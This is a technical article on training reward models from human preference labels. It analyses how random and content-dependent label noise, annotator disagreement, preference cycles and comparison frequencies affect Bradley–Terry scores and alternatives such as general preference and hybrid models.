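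Random flips mainly increase the number of labels needed. The number needed to tell which of two responses annotators prefer is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the preference rate's distance from 50%, so flipping labels at rate ε multiplies it by about 1/(1 − 2ε)². That is 2.8 times as many labels at ε = 0.2 and 25 times as many at ε = 0.4. A large dataset can tolerate a good deal of random noise, but a small one with the same flip rate may leave many preferences undecided.

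If the flip rate is known, developers can also undo the shrinkage by inverting the formula. An observed 65% at ε = 0.2 gives (0.65 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 75%. This correction works only if all labels are equally likely to flip.

### Experiments with corrupted labels

Afsharrad and colleagues tested their ordinal model by corrupting the HelpSteer2 training labels and measuring accuracy on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, where the worse response in the hard cases is deliberately longer and better formatted. In their random-noise condition, they replaced a chosen share of the labels with a uniform draw from the seven levels. Three of those levels point the wrong way, three point the right way and one is a tie, so replacing 50% of the labels reverses about 21% of the preferences (second column).

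| Labels replaced | Preferences reversed | RewardBench accuracy | RM-Bench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 11% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 21% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 32% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 43% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

Flipping half the labels at random would leave no information about which response is better, as in the bottom row, so the 0.757 is not the accuracy of a reward model with half its labels flipped. The model is also an ordinal regression, so none of these figures measures how a Bradley–Terry model performs with flipped labels.

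The steady decline is roughly what the inverse-square rule predicts. After 50% replacement, about 23% of the labels that still express a preference point the wrong way, so the 8,677 training labels carry roughly as much information about direction as 2,500 clean ones. The model can still learn the order of the responses, but it has less evidence for it. Benchmark results depend only on which response scores higher, so a uniform shrinkage of the margins would not affect them.

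Small differences between the rows deserve little weight, because scores in individual categories evidently move by many points for reasons unrelated to the noise rate. Accuracy on the reasoning questions in RewardBench went from 0.804 without noise to 0.722, 0.619, 0.724 and 0.668 as the noise increased, so even completely random labels appeared to do better than 50% replacement. The researchers added no noise to the "None" row, but HelpSteer2 already contains real disputes.

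In a milder condition, they moved labels one level up or down at random. RewardBench accuracy stayed between 0.808 and 0.846 even when they moved every label, which they attribute to the learned cut-offs. A simpler explanation is that a one-level move can turn a slight preference into a tie but can never reverse it.

The closest evidence on Bradley–Terry training comes from *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026). Using two small base models from Google, they compared the standard loss with their own variant, which builds each score from a small number of non-negative features. The table shows the variant's lead on RewardBench in points.

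| Training pairs | Base model | Lead with clean labels | Lead with 25% label noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | Gemma 2B | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| 40,000 | Gemma 2 2B | 4.0 | 13.1 |
| 400,000 | Gemma 2B | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| 400,000 | Gemma 2 2B | 2.0 | 3.1 |

Noise hurt the standard loss much more than the variant in one of the four comparisons, which used a small training set. With ten times the data, noise barely changed the gap between them. This is consistent with extra labels making up for the harm from noise, although the gap between two models doesn't show how much either one got worse.

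In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) flipped 5% to 20% of labels in a different setting. Their reward models learn from single responses labeled good or bad, not from comparisons, and the researchers measured the error in the predicted value instead of the ordering. With 20% of labels flipped on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the average absolute error was 0.273 for ordinary training and 0.074 for their proposed method. Much of that gap could come from predictions shrinking toward 0.5. A model that fits the flipped labels perfectly predicts 0.8 for responses whose true label is 1, an error of 0.2 even if it ranks every response correctly. Flips therefore look more harmful on this measure than on accuracy.

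### Errors and tastes that depend on the content

Random flips do limited harm because they are unrelated to the responses. Suppose careful annotators would always choose the better response, but 20% of the actual labels are wrong. If the errors are spread evenly across pairs, 80% of each pair's labels favor the better response, and the margin is 1.39.

Suppose annotators choose wrongly 10% of the time on four fifths of the pairs, and 60% of the time on the remaining fifth, where the worse response is fluent and hides an error. The overall error rate is still 20%. A model that can tell the two groups apart learns a margin of 2.20 on the easy pairs and −0.405 on the hard ones, where it now prefers the worse response. Collecting more labels makes the estimate of this wrong margin more precise but doesn't correct it. Pan and colleagues call this kind of labeling error instance-dependent noise.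 They prove that the expected training loss on a response is a weighted average of the loss against its true label and the loss against wrong ones, and that the error rate for that response sets the weights. For a binary label, the wrong label has more weight once the error rate exceeds one half.

When annotators differ in taste, there may be no correct label to recover. Suppose 60% of labels favour the longer response. This could happen because everyone prefers longer responses and 40% of the labels were flipped at random, or because 60% of people want detail and 40% want brevity. With one anonymous label per pair, the two datasets look the same. Correcting for 40% flips would produce a unanimous preference for longer responses, which is right in the first case but erases the preferences of 40% of people in the second.

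Annotator identities could distinguish the two cases. Given ten pairs that differ mainly in length, an annotator from the first population, where labels are randomly flipped, would choose the shorter response about four times, with no particular pattern. An annotator from the second, where people really disagree, would choose it nearly every time or almost never. MultiPref's annotators judged about 225 pairs each and HelpSteer2's about 75, so developers who keep annotator identities could run this check. Without identities, the fitted scores reflect each response's Borda count, its average win rate across all annotators.

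### How noisy are the public datasets?

Published estimates of label noise vary widely. Pan and colleagues checked five common datasets with Cleanlab, an open-source program that flags a label when a trained classifier confidently predicts a different one.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Samples | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
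| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

HH-RLHF is Anthropic's set of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and SHP infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments. The 39% and 48% in the last two rows measure how often a label goes against a classifier's prediction, not how often annotators were wrong. Nobody asked a second annotator, and no figure in the table counts contradictions between people.

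The datasets also differ in their labels. The three with low estimates contain ratings of individual responses, which the researchers converted to "good" or "bad" at a cut-off, while HH-RLHF only records which of two responses won. Its 321,600 samples are exactly twice the 160,800 pairs in the public training set, which suggests that each response became a separate example, labelled as chosen or rejected. If so, a classifier that judges each response on its own merits would disagree with many accurate labels. For example, if one pair's responses deserve 8 and 7 out of 10 and another's deserve 3 and 2, the classifier would flag the labels on the rejected 7 and the chosen 3, although the annotators chose correctly in both pairs.

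If 47.77% of SHP's labels had flipped at random, no model could correctly predict more than about 52% of held-out labels from the same source, because those labels would have flipped too. If a model does much better than that, the 47.77% estimate must include something other than random error.

Low estimates need the same caution. UltraFeedback's ratings come from GPT-4. If an AI judge always overrated long answers, a classifier could easily predict its labels, so Cleanlab would flag few of them. Pan and colleagues still take the low figures as evidence that the labels can serve as ground truth. For comparison, annotators disputed 24% of the pairs in HelpSteer2, NVIDIA's successor to HelpSteer.

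The definition matters in practice because the method of Pan and colleagues uses the estimated noise rate to decide how much of the data to ignore. During training, it leaves out the labels that fit worst with the model's predictions for similar texts. This is a sensible way to remove accidental flips, but it assumes that correct labels are the more consistent ones, as the researchers acknowledge. Labels from a minority that consistently prefers short answers would look just like the ones the method discards.

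## A cycle of three responses with evenly matched labels

A Bradley–Terry model can exactly match how annotators' votes split on a single isolated pair, but a preference cycle can leave it unable to match the split on any pair. In a simple example, annotators compare each pair of three responses, A, B and C, equally often. A share p of them prefer A to B, the same share prefer B to C, and the same share prefer C to A. The three people in the example by Munos and colleagues produce this cycle with p = 2/3.

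### Why the three scores come out equal

Suppose annotators compare each pair 300 times and p is 2/3. A then wins 200 comparisons against B and 100 against C, B wins 200 against C and 100 against A, and C wins 200 against A and 100 against B, so each response wins 300 of its 600 comparisons. By the balance rule that Butler and Whelan state, the fitted scores must give each response 300 expected wins. Any three equal scores do this because they predict 50% for every pair, and unequal scores do not.

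The fitted margins are therefore all zero. In the labels, each link of the cycle has log odds of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so the log odds around the cycle sum to 3 ln 2 ≈ 2.08. The model's margins must sum to zero, and the model underestimates each link's log odds by ln 2.

The value of p makes no difference, because each response wins a share p of its comparisons against one rival and 1 − p against the other, so it wins half overall. The last column of the table gives the loss of a model that predicts every proportion correctly.

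| Share holding each preference | Cycle sum | Fitted margins | Bradley–Terry loss per label | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 2.08 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.637 |
| 75% | 3.30 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.562 |
| 90% | 6.59 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.325 |
| 99% | 13.79 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.056 |
| 100% | no limit | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |

The Bradley–Terry loss is ln 2 per label in every row, the same as for guessing each label by coin toss. Unanimous labels on an isolated pair push the margin up without limit, but 900 unanimous labels in a balanced cycle leave every margin at zero.

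Training moves the scores to this point from wherever they start. Suppose the labels are unanimous and the scores begin at 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C. The labels for A over B and B over C agree with these scores, and each pushes with a force of 0.27. The label for C over A contradicts them by a margin of 2 and pushes with a force of 0.88. The net force is 0.61 downward on A and 0.61 upward on C, while the forces on B cancel. The net forces shrink as the scores move closer together and reach zero when all three are equal.

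The fitted scores also do not depend on the direction of the cycle. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects arguments that lead to the Bradley–Terry formula, one of which starts from the requirement that win totals contain everything the data can reveal about the scores. If we reverse one majority label on each link of the cycle, each response loses one win and gains another, so the win totals and the fitted scores stay the same. Reversing 50 labels on each link turns the 200–100 splits into 150–150 splits, and reversing 100 turns them into 100–200 splits, a cycle in the opposite direction. A Bradley–Terry model gives all three datasets the same scores.

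The same paper also shows that if three annotators each judge a different pair, the formula gives the outcome "A over B, B over C, C over A" the same probability as the opposite cycle. The fitted model gives each cycle a probability of 1/8, but at p = 2/3 the real probabilities are 8/27 and 1/27, or about 30% and 4%. The logarithm of their ratio, 8, is the cycle sum, 2.08.

Training settles on 50% even when nobody's preferences look like that. *To stay discovered* (2018) explains this using entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is. Of all the sets of win probabilities that produce the same expected win totals, the Bradley–Terry probabilities have the highest entropy. If every response wins half of its comparisons, the highest-entropy set is 50% for every pair. A margin of zero can therefore come from a cycle in which everyone has a firm opinion, as well as from indifferent annotators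 or annotators split evenly between opposite preferences.

### How many of the labels a ranking can satisfy

Developers usually judge reward models by accuracy, the share of labels for which the preferred response has the higher score. Suppose the three preferences are unanimous. Of the six possible rankings without ties, ABC, BCA and CAB each agree with two of the three labels, while ACB, CBA and BAC each agree with one. A model that gives one score per response can't exceed 66.7% accuracy, and one that ranks the responses at random averages 50%. In a balanced loop of four responses, with labels only between neighbours, the maximum is 75%, and with five it is 80%.

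If annotators split two to one on each link, accuracy against individual labels is even lower. A ranking that agrees with the majority on two links matches two thirds of the labels on those links and one third on the other, or 55.6% overall. A model that could represent the cycle would reach 66.7%.

The training loss does not favor a ranking that satisfies two labels over one that satisfies one. Scores of 1, 0 and −1 for A, B and C satisfy two of the three unanimous labels, and scores of −1, 0 and 1 satisfy only one, but both have an average loss of 0.918. The loss on each label equals a term that depends only on the size of the margin, minus half the margin. The margins around a loop add up to zero, so the second terms cancel and the average loss depends only on the sizes of the margins.

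Very small margins barely affect the loss. Scores of 0.1, 0 and −0.1 raise it from 0.693 to 0.696, but their ranking is either 66.7% or 33.3% accurate, depending on its direction. A well-trained model's accuracy on a balanced cycle therefore depends on the small score differences that remain at the end of training.

### Cycles built from UltraFeedback

In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on cycles built from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated responses on four criteria. They looked for sets of three responses to the same prompt whose ranking changed with the criterion. One example comes from a request for the history and significance of the Mississippi Arts Center in Jackson.

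| Response | Instruction following | Honesty | Truthfulness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

If response A beats B on honesty, B beats C on truthfulness, and C beats A on helpfulness, recording each comparison only as "chosen" and "rejected" gives three labels that form a cycle. The researchers made four sets of such cycles, each using a different three of four criteria and containing between 216 and 363 items. Starting from Gemma-2B-it, a small chat model from Google, they trained a Bradley–Terry model and a general preference model on each set for 50 passes through the data.

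The fourth column of the table, calculated from the accuracy figures, gives the share of cycles in which the Bradley–Terry model must have satisfied two labels rather than one. The calculation assumes that the accuracy covers all three labels of every cycle.

| Criteria | General preference model | Bradley–Terry model | Cycles with two labels satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness | 100% | 62.4% | 87% |
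| Instruction following, truthfulness, helpfulness | 100% | 61.6% | 85% |
| Instruction following, honesty, helpfulness | 100% | 50.0% | 50% |
| Instruction following, honesty, truthfulness | 100% | 62.9% | 89% |

Zhang and colleagues describe the Bradley–Terry models as performing like random guessing, but that is true of only one of the four sets. On the other three, accuracy was within about five points of the 66.7% ceiling. Luck is unlikely to explain this, because random rankings would give an accuracy between about 46% and 54% in 19 cases out of 20, even if the smallest set contained only 72 cycles of three pairs each.

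The high figures are puzzling because the loss doesn't favour the better rankings. The models may never have converged, since the researchers trained on one item at a time and each step tilted the scores towards the most recent label. Or the training data may not have included all three pairs of every cycle. A model trained only on A over B and B over C would learn both, rank C last and score two out of three on the full cycle. The paper doesn't contain enough detail to decide between these explanations. Either way, 62% accuracy isn't evidence that a scalar model learned most of a cycle, because any ranking satisfies at least one label in three.

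### How a general preference model represents a cycle

A general preference model gives each response a vector instead of a single score. In the simplest version, the vector has two numbers and can be drawn as an arrow from the centre of a circle. If every arrow has length one, the preference score for one response over another is the sine of the anticlockwise angle from the first response's arrow to the second's. The score is positive when the second arrow is less than half a turn ahead of the first, and negative when it is more.

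If A is at 0°, B at 120° and C at 240°, the anticlockwise angle from each response to the next is 120°, including from C back to A. The sine of 120° is 0.87, so each response has a positive score against the next, and the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. These scores are log odds, like reward margins, and multiplying them by 0.80 gives 0.69 for each pair. The model then predicts a two-to-one majority for each pair, and its loss falls from 0.693 to the lowest possible value, 0.637.

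In algebra, if the vectors are (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), the score for the first response over the second is

s = x₁y₂ − y₁x₂.

Zhang and colleagues write this by using a matrix to rotate the first vector by 90°, then taking its inner product with the second. They call the matrix a skew-symmetric operator because swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the score. If the model gives A a 70% chance of beating B, it automatically gives B a 30% chance of beating A. A response compared with itself has a score of zero.

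The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which the second number is 1 for every response and the first is the reward r, which makes the formula r₁ − r₂. The tips of all the arrows then lie on one horizontal line above the centre, so the arrows fit within half a turn and cannot surround the centre as a cycle requires.

Longer vectors add further planes, each with its own pair of numbers, and the model sums the scores from all of them. Zhang and colleagues prove that with k responses, vectors with 2k entries can reproduce any table of log odds. Their implementation scales each vector to length one and adds a component that computes each plane's weight from the prompt alone. It also divides the scores by 0.1 before applying the logistic function. If all the weights are one, a score of 0.87 then gives a predicted probability of 99.98%, so the model can fit unanimous labels almost perfectly.

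Some earlier reward models can also represent cycles, because they read both responses together and predict the winner directly. Comparing 100 responses this way takes 4,950 runs of the model, one for each pair, and the prediction can depend on which response comes first. A general preference model needs only 100 runs, one to compute each response's vector. It still doesn't identify a best response in a balanced cycle, where each response beats one rival and loses to the other by the same amount.

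The 100% accuracy in the experiment confirms that the model can store cycles, as the theory predicts, but is much weaker evidence that it can predict them. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy "on the training dataset but with different comparison pairs", and don't explain what differed. Knowing that A beats B and B beats C does not determine whether A beats C, so a perfect score on unseen comparisons would be remarkable. Training and evaluation probably shared most of their content. After 50 passes over a few hundred items, a language model with two billion parameters could memorise them. A test with new prompts would show whether the text of three responses reveals that they form a cycle, and in which direction.

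### A cycle with a clear winner above it

In practice, a cycle may involve only some of the responses. Three answers with different strengths might beat each other in turn, while a fourth is better than all of them. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, built a "dominant plus cycle" dataset of this kind, also from UltraFeedback. To each cycle of three responses they added a fourth, D, rated higher than the others on every criterion used. Each prompt then has six pairs, three of them involving D.

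A Bradley–Terry model ranks D first. D never loses, so its margin over the others grows throughout training, while the scores of A, B and C converge as before. The model satisfies all three labels that involve D and at most two of the three in the cycle, so its accuracy is at most 5/6, or 83.3%. If small leftover score differences decide the order of A, B and C at random, its accuracy averages 75%.

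Huang and colleagues compared a general preference model with their own Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model. In both, accuracy rose from about 50% to 75% as the models learned that D wins, then towards 100% as they learned the cycle. The hybrid model reached 75% sooner and ended with higher accuracy than a general preference model with vectors of length four. With vectors of length two, the general preference model failed to learn the cycle. The researchers give only approximate accuracies, and they report neither the size of the dataset nor a result for a Bradley–Terry model.

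The failure with two numbers is geometric. D beats a response only if that response's arrow lies less than half a turn ahead of D's. To beat A, B and C, D needs all three arrows in the half of the circle ahead of its own. But then the response whose arrow is nearest to D's beats the other two, so there is no cycle. The model can either keep the cycle and have D beat only two of the three, or have D beat all three and get one of the cycle's labels wrong. Either way, it satisfies at most five of the six labels, the same as a Bradley–Terry model.

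Vectors with four components can represent both the cycle and D's dominance, because A, B and C can form their cycle in one plane while D beats them in the other. Huang and colleagues also claim that, for vectors with any number of components, some cycle rules out a dominant response. Their proof doesn't establish this, because it shows only that no dominant response fits when the same cycle occupies every plane at once. That cycle would also fit in a single plane if the vectors had larger values there, leaving the other planes free for D. A more complicated cycle that needed every plane might still support the claim.

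The hybrid model adds an ordinary reward to the vectors, so that the score for one response over another is

s = r₁ − r₂ + (score from the vectors).

This follows from a game theory result that any set of log odds splits in exactly one way into a part that comes from one score per response and a remainder, the cyclic component, that averages zero for every response. Suppose D beats each of the others with 90% probability, while A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. Averaging each response's log odds over all four responses, counting its log odds against itself as zero, gives D a score of 1.65 and each of the others −0.55. The difference of 2.20 equals the log odds of 90%, so the remainder is zero for every pair that includes D. It is 0.69 on each link of the cycle.

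A trained hybrid model may not fully separate the ordinary ranking from the cycle. The vector term is purely cyclic only if the vectors average to zero across responses. When Huang and colleagues checked a model trained on a general preference dataset, the average was about (0.13, −0.51). The vectors evidently contained some of the ordinary ranking, so a developer can't safely read r as a response's overall quality and the vector term as the disagreement.

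The hybrid model is also a special case of the general preference model. A Bradley–Terry model is a general preference model with one vector entry held constant, so the smallest hybrid is a general preference model with vectors of length four and one plane reserved for an ordinary reward. Since an unrestricted model with vectors of that length can represent the same preferences, the hybrid's faster learning must come from having this structure built in.

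### The criterion behind each label

Both studies produced their cycles by switching the criterion between comparisons and omitting it from the model's input. In the Mississippi example, a scalar model that received the criterion along with the prompt could give A a 5 and B a 2 for honesty, B a 5 and C a 3 for truthfulness, and C a 5 and A a 4 for helpfulness. Its scores would then agree with all three labels. This works for every item in these datasets because the labels on any one criterion come from numerical ratings, which can't form a cycle.

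The experiments therefore show what happens when the criterion is hidden context. The problem is easy to fix if annotation records include the criterion, but for most preference data nobody knows which criterion an annotator had in mind. A general preference model can fit the labels without that information. However, it treats the cycle as a property of the three responses, so it would predict the same cycle for a user who cares only about honesty.

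Zhang and colleagues argue that cycles also occur when the criteria stay the same, and they illustrate this with the Mississippi responses. They say A beats B because it is more accurate, some evaluators prefer B to C because B describes the right institution, and others prefer C to A because C is more thorough. The reason changes at every step, and apparently the evaluators do too. Zhang and colleagues cite no labels from actual evaluators, and the ratings contradict the first step, since B has a 5 for truthfulness and A has a 3. Averaging each response's four ratings gives 4.25 for C, 3.5 for A and 3.25 for B, which is a ranking without a cycle.

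## A cycle whose comparisons are unequal in number or strength

The three responses in a cycle get equal scores when every link has the same number of labels and an equally large majority, which is rare in real data. An imbalance gives the responses different scores, even if it comes only from how the labels were collected.

### One label recorded twice

Suppose a dataset contains the labels A over B, B over C and C over A, and the annotation software saves the first label twice. A then has two wins and one loss, B has one win and two losses, and C has one of each. By the balance rule, each response's expected number of wins under the fitted scores must equal its actual number of wins.

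For C, this means σ(r(C) − r(A)) + σ(r(C) − r(B)) = 1. Two values of σ add up to 1 only if the margins inside them are opposite, so C lies exactly midway between A and B. If d is the margin r(A) − r(B), then A leads C by d/2, and A's two wins require

2σ(d) + σ(d/2) = 2.

The left side is 1.5 at d = 0 and 2.08 at d = 1, so the solution lies between 0 and 1, at d ≈ 0.84. The scores are +0.42 for A, 0 for C and −0.42 for B.

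The resulting ranking, A, C, B, agrees with only two of the four labels, the two copies of A over B. The rankings A, B, C and C, A, B would each agree with three. Training still produces the less accurate ranking because its loss is lower, at 0.642 per label. Scores in the order A, B, C can't get below 0.651. They contradict only the label C over A, but by the widest margin in the ranking, and the loss grows with the size of the error. The fitted scores contradict two labels, but by only 0.42 each.

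More copies widen the gap without changing the order.

| Copies of A over B | r(A) − r(B) | Labels the fitted ranking satisfies | Most that any ranking can satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | tie | 2 of 3 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| 5 | 1.80 | 5 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| 10 | 2.48 | 10 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| 100 | 4.69 | 100 of 102 | 101 of 102 |

The loss treats ten copies of the A-over-B label identically whether they come from ten annotators who agree or from a software fault. Even ten real annotators would have compared only A with B, yet the model gives A a 78% chance of beating C, although the only label on that pair favours C. If the software had repeated B over C instead, B would have ranked first, and repeating C over A would have put C first.

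### A wrong ranking without a cycle of majorities

Unequal strength can cause the same problem even when the majority preferences form a consistent ranking. Xing constructs a case with three responses whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. Annotators have no default tendencies, but they attend to some pairs more than others. The log odds for each pair are the attention multiplied by the difference in reward, and ε is any small positive number.

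| Pair | Difference in reward | Attention | Log odds | Majority if ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | ε | ε | 60% |
| A over C | 2 | ε/2 | ε | 60% |
| B over C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε | 88% |

Annotators give ten times as much attention to comparing B with C as to comparing A with C, perhaps because C's mistake is obvious next to B but easy to miss next to A. The majority still prefers the better response in each pair.

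When annotators compare all pairs equally often and the preferences are weak, each response's fitted score is close to the average of its log odds against all three responses, where its log odds against itself are zero. The averages are (ε + ε)/3 = 2ε/3 for A, (−ε + 5ε)/3 = 4ε/3 for B and (−ε − 5ε)/3 = −2ε for C. Adding 2ε to each makes C's score zero, A's 8ε/3 and B's 10ε/3. So B ranks first, although most annotators prefer A to B.

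The log odds from A to B to C and back to A sum to ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε. Scores that matched the first two log odds would put A ahead of C by 6ε, but the labels put A ahead by only ε. The three preferences are consistent about the order of the responses but not about the distances between them. The fit spreads the 5ε surplus evenly over the loop, subtracting 5ε/3 from each link. Annotators prefer A to B by only ε, so the margin on that link becomes ε − 5ε/3 = −2ε/3.

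Xing notes that solving the equations exactly at ε = 0.4 gives the same order. The scores are then about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. The model predicts that 47% of annotators prefer A to B, compared with 60% in the labels.

A is the Condorcet winner, the response that a majority prefers to each of the others. B has the higher Borda count because it averages a 64% win rate (40% against A and 88% against C), while A averages 60%. When every pair is compared equally often, Bradley–Terry scores always rank the responses in the same order as the Borda count.

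The same reversal had already appeared in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022), a study of the Elo ratings that chess organisations use to rank players. Fitting Elo scores to a table of win probabilities is the same calculation as a Bradley–Terry fit in which every pair counts equally. In the paper's example, player 1 beats players 2 and 3 with probability γ, and player 2 beats player 3 with probability δ. When γ is close to 50% and δ is close to 100%, player 2 gets a higher score than player 1.

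Under the balance rule, player 2 ranks first exactly when δ > 3γ − 1, because player 1's win rates add up to 2γ and player 2's to 1 − γ + δ. This can happen only if γ is below two thirds. If γ and δ can each be anything from 50% to 100%, one sixth of the possible combinations produce the wrong order.

Bertrand and colleagues propose giving each player two numbers instead of one and combining them with the formula that a general preference model uses within a single plane. If these two-number vectors can have any length, the formula can exactly fit any table of log odds for three responses, including Xing's example.

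Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, set out three standard conditions on a triple where A beats B and B beats C. Weak transitivity requires that A beat C at least half the time. Moderate transitivity requires that A beat C at least as often as the smaller of the other two win rates, and strong transitivity at least as often as the larger. Bradley–Terry preferences always satisfy the strong condition. Xing's example shows that the order can go wrong even when the moderate condition holds. A beats C 60% of the time, which matches the smaller rate but falls below the larger rate of 88%, so the example fails only the strong condition.

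If the preferences satisfy the strong condition and annotators compare every pair equally often, the fitted order is correct. A response that beats another then also does at least as well against every third response, so its overall win rate is higher. If the strong condition fails, the fitted order can be wrong even when the majority preferences contain no cycle.

### Weighted least squares near even odds

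Averaging log odds is a special case of a more general result. Xing proves that when all the preferences are close to 50%, finding the scores that diverge least from the data becomes an ordinary weighted least-squares problem. The scores minimise the sum, over all pairs, of

(share of comparisons) × (observed log odds − reward margin)².

This is because σ(z) is almost linear near zero, where σ(z) ≈ ½ + z/4. The loss gradient with respect to a pair's margin is then approximately proportional to the difference between the margin and the observed log odds. The error in this approximation shrinks with the cube of the largest log odds, so it falls quickly as preferences weaken.

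The weights in this formula are sampling frequencies, and they can change the ranking. In Xing's example, A and B tie if annotators compare them twice as often as each of the other two pairs. At three times as often, A scores 22ε/7 and B scores 20ε/7, so the right response ranks first. Leaving out the comparisons of A with C also restores the correct order, because the remaining data contain no cycle. A then scores 6ε and B scores 5ε.

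The least-squares approximation becomes less reliable as preferences move away from even odds. Okahara and colleagues explain that if annotators reported the size of each difference, a complete and balanced design would let a misspecified model recover the part of the preferences that one score per response can represent. With win–loss labels, a balanced design no longer guarantees this, because the model is fit to probabilities, which are a nonlinear (logistic) function of the log odds.

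Xing's pattern shows the difference if ε is larger than he intended. At ε = 1, annotators prefer A to B and A to C 73% of the time and B to C 99.3% of the time. The average log odds still put B first, by 2/3, but the Bradley–Terry fit puts A first because A has the higher average win rate, 73% against B's 63%. The fit switches from B to A at about ε = 0.63, because B's win rate against C is already near 100% while A's win rates are still rising. An ordinary reward calculated by averaging log odds, as in the decomposition behind the hybrid model of Huang and colleagues, would rank these responses differently from a standard reward model.

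### Which pairs annotators see

Changing how often each pair in a cycle is compared can make the reward model rank any of the responses first. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) uses the cycle from the three-person example of Munos and colleagues, but replaces the three people with three equally common types of annotator. If the dataset contains no comparison of A with C, the reward model ranks A first. If a different pair is missing, it can rank B or C first instead.

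They mistakenly write that all annotators prefer A to B and B to C. In their population, only two thirds hold each preference. Two-thirds preferences give the same ranking, with a finite margin of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 on each of the two observed pairs. The table gives the fitted result when annotators compare A with C more or less often than they compare each of the other pairs.

| Comparisons of A with C | r(A) − r(C) | Ranking |
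|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | A, B, C |
| Half as many as for each other pair | 0.34 | A, B, C |
| Equally many | 0 | tie |
| Twice as many | −0.27 | C, B, A |
| Ten times as many | −0.59 | C, B, A |

In every row, two thirds of annotators prefer C to A. Comparing two responses less often helps the less preferred one, because it has fewer comparisons against a stronger rival. B wins if there are too few comparisons of A with B, and C wins if there are too few of B with C.

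Developers don't usually choose these frequencies pair by pair. Munos and colleagues consider data in which one policy writes both responses, so how often a pair occurs depends on how often the policy writes each response. If the policy writes A half the time, and B and C a quarter of the time each, the two pairs containing A are each twice as common as the pair of B and C. The fitted scores are +0.17 for C, 0 for A and −0.17 for B, so the response that beats the most common one scores highest.

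If a later policy wrote C half the time, the same calculation would put B first, and a policy that mostly wrote B would produce data favouring A. Munos and colleagues similarly conclude that developers who repeatedly collect data and train a policy need to relearn the reward model each time, because the old scores depend on the old mixture of responses. A preference model that reads both responses together ideally has no such dependence, although Munos and colleagues acknowledge that limited data or an imperfect fit can introduce one.

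The ranking can also depend on the mix of annotators. In another of their examples, each of three types of people has a firm preference between one pair of responses and is indifferent about the other pairs. Together, the three preferences form a cycle. With equal numbers of each type, the three responses tie. If one type falls from 33.3% to 32.3% of the population and the others grow equally, the first response scores highest, leading the second by 0.02. If that type instead rises to 34.3%, the second response leads the first by 0.02. A small change in recruitment can therefore reverse their order, and so could random variation in who answers.

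These results come from theorems and exactly solved examples. They establish the best-fitting scores, but not how much a large trained reward model's ranking changes when developers resample its data.

### How this differs from ordinary sampling error

Statisticians have long studied how the choice of comparisons affects Bradley–Terry scores, but mostly on the assumption that the model is true. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) bounds the error in the margin between any two items. One part of the bound depends on how well connected the whole comparison graph is, and the other on the effective resistance between the two items, which is the electrical resistance there would be between them if every comparison were a wire of the same resistance. This resistance is lower, and the margin more precise, when several short routes connect the items than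 when a single long chain does.

Suppose A, B and C are about equally good, the Bradley–Terry model is true, and annotators compare each pair 300 times. The estimated margin between A and C then has a standard error of about 0.09. Without any direct A–C comparisons, the effective resistance between A and C triples and the standard error rises to about 0.16. The estimate still centres on the true margin, and enough labels on the other two pairs would bring it arbitrarily close.

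In the cycle, leaving out the same comparisons moves the margin itself from 0 to 1.39, and more labels only make the estimate of 1.39 more precise. The guarantees from graph theory don't apply here because the cycle has no true scores for the estimates to approach. *Graph-monotone entrywise guarantees for MLE and Rank Centrality on general comparison graphs* (2026) notes that even when true scores exist, most sharp guarantees for individual scores assume that every pair is equally likely to enter the dataset, which may not hold in real data collection.

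### What settles the order when each pair has one label

All the calculations above assume that the same responses are compared repeatedly. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review, notes that a global ranking requires a connected comparison graph. Typical reward data have no such graph, so the ranking has to come from the network that computes the scores. The network also has to determine the order within a cycle of kinds of response when the labels alone leave a tie.

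One candidate is initialisation, the random values from which training starts. Suppose a model could score four responses freely and had one label for A over B and another for C over D. Each training step raises the winner's score by as much as it lowers the loser's, so each pair's total score never changes. Whether A ends up above C depends partly on those starting totals, since no label connects the two pairs. A neural network doesn't keep the totals fixed, because its responses share weights, but its starting weights could still influence comparisons that the labels don't settle. This is an inference, since the analyses by Xing and by Bertrand and colleagues use exactly fitted scores on connected comparisons, where the starting point makes no difference.

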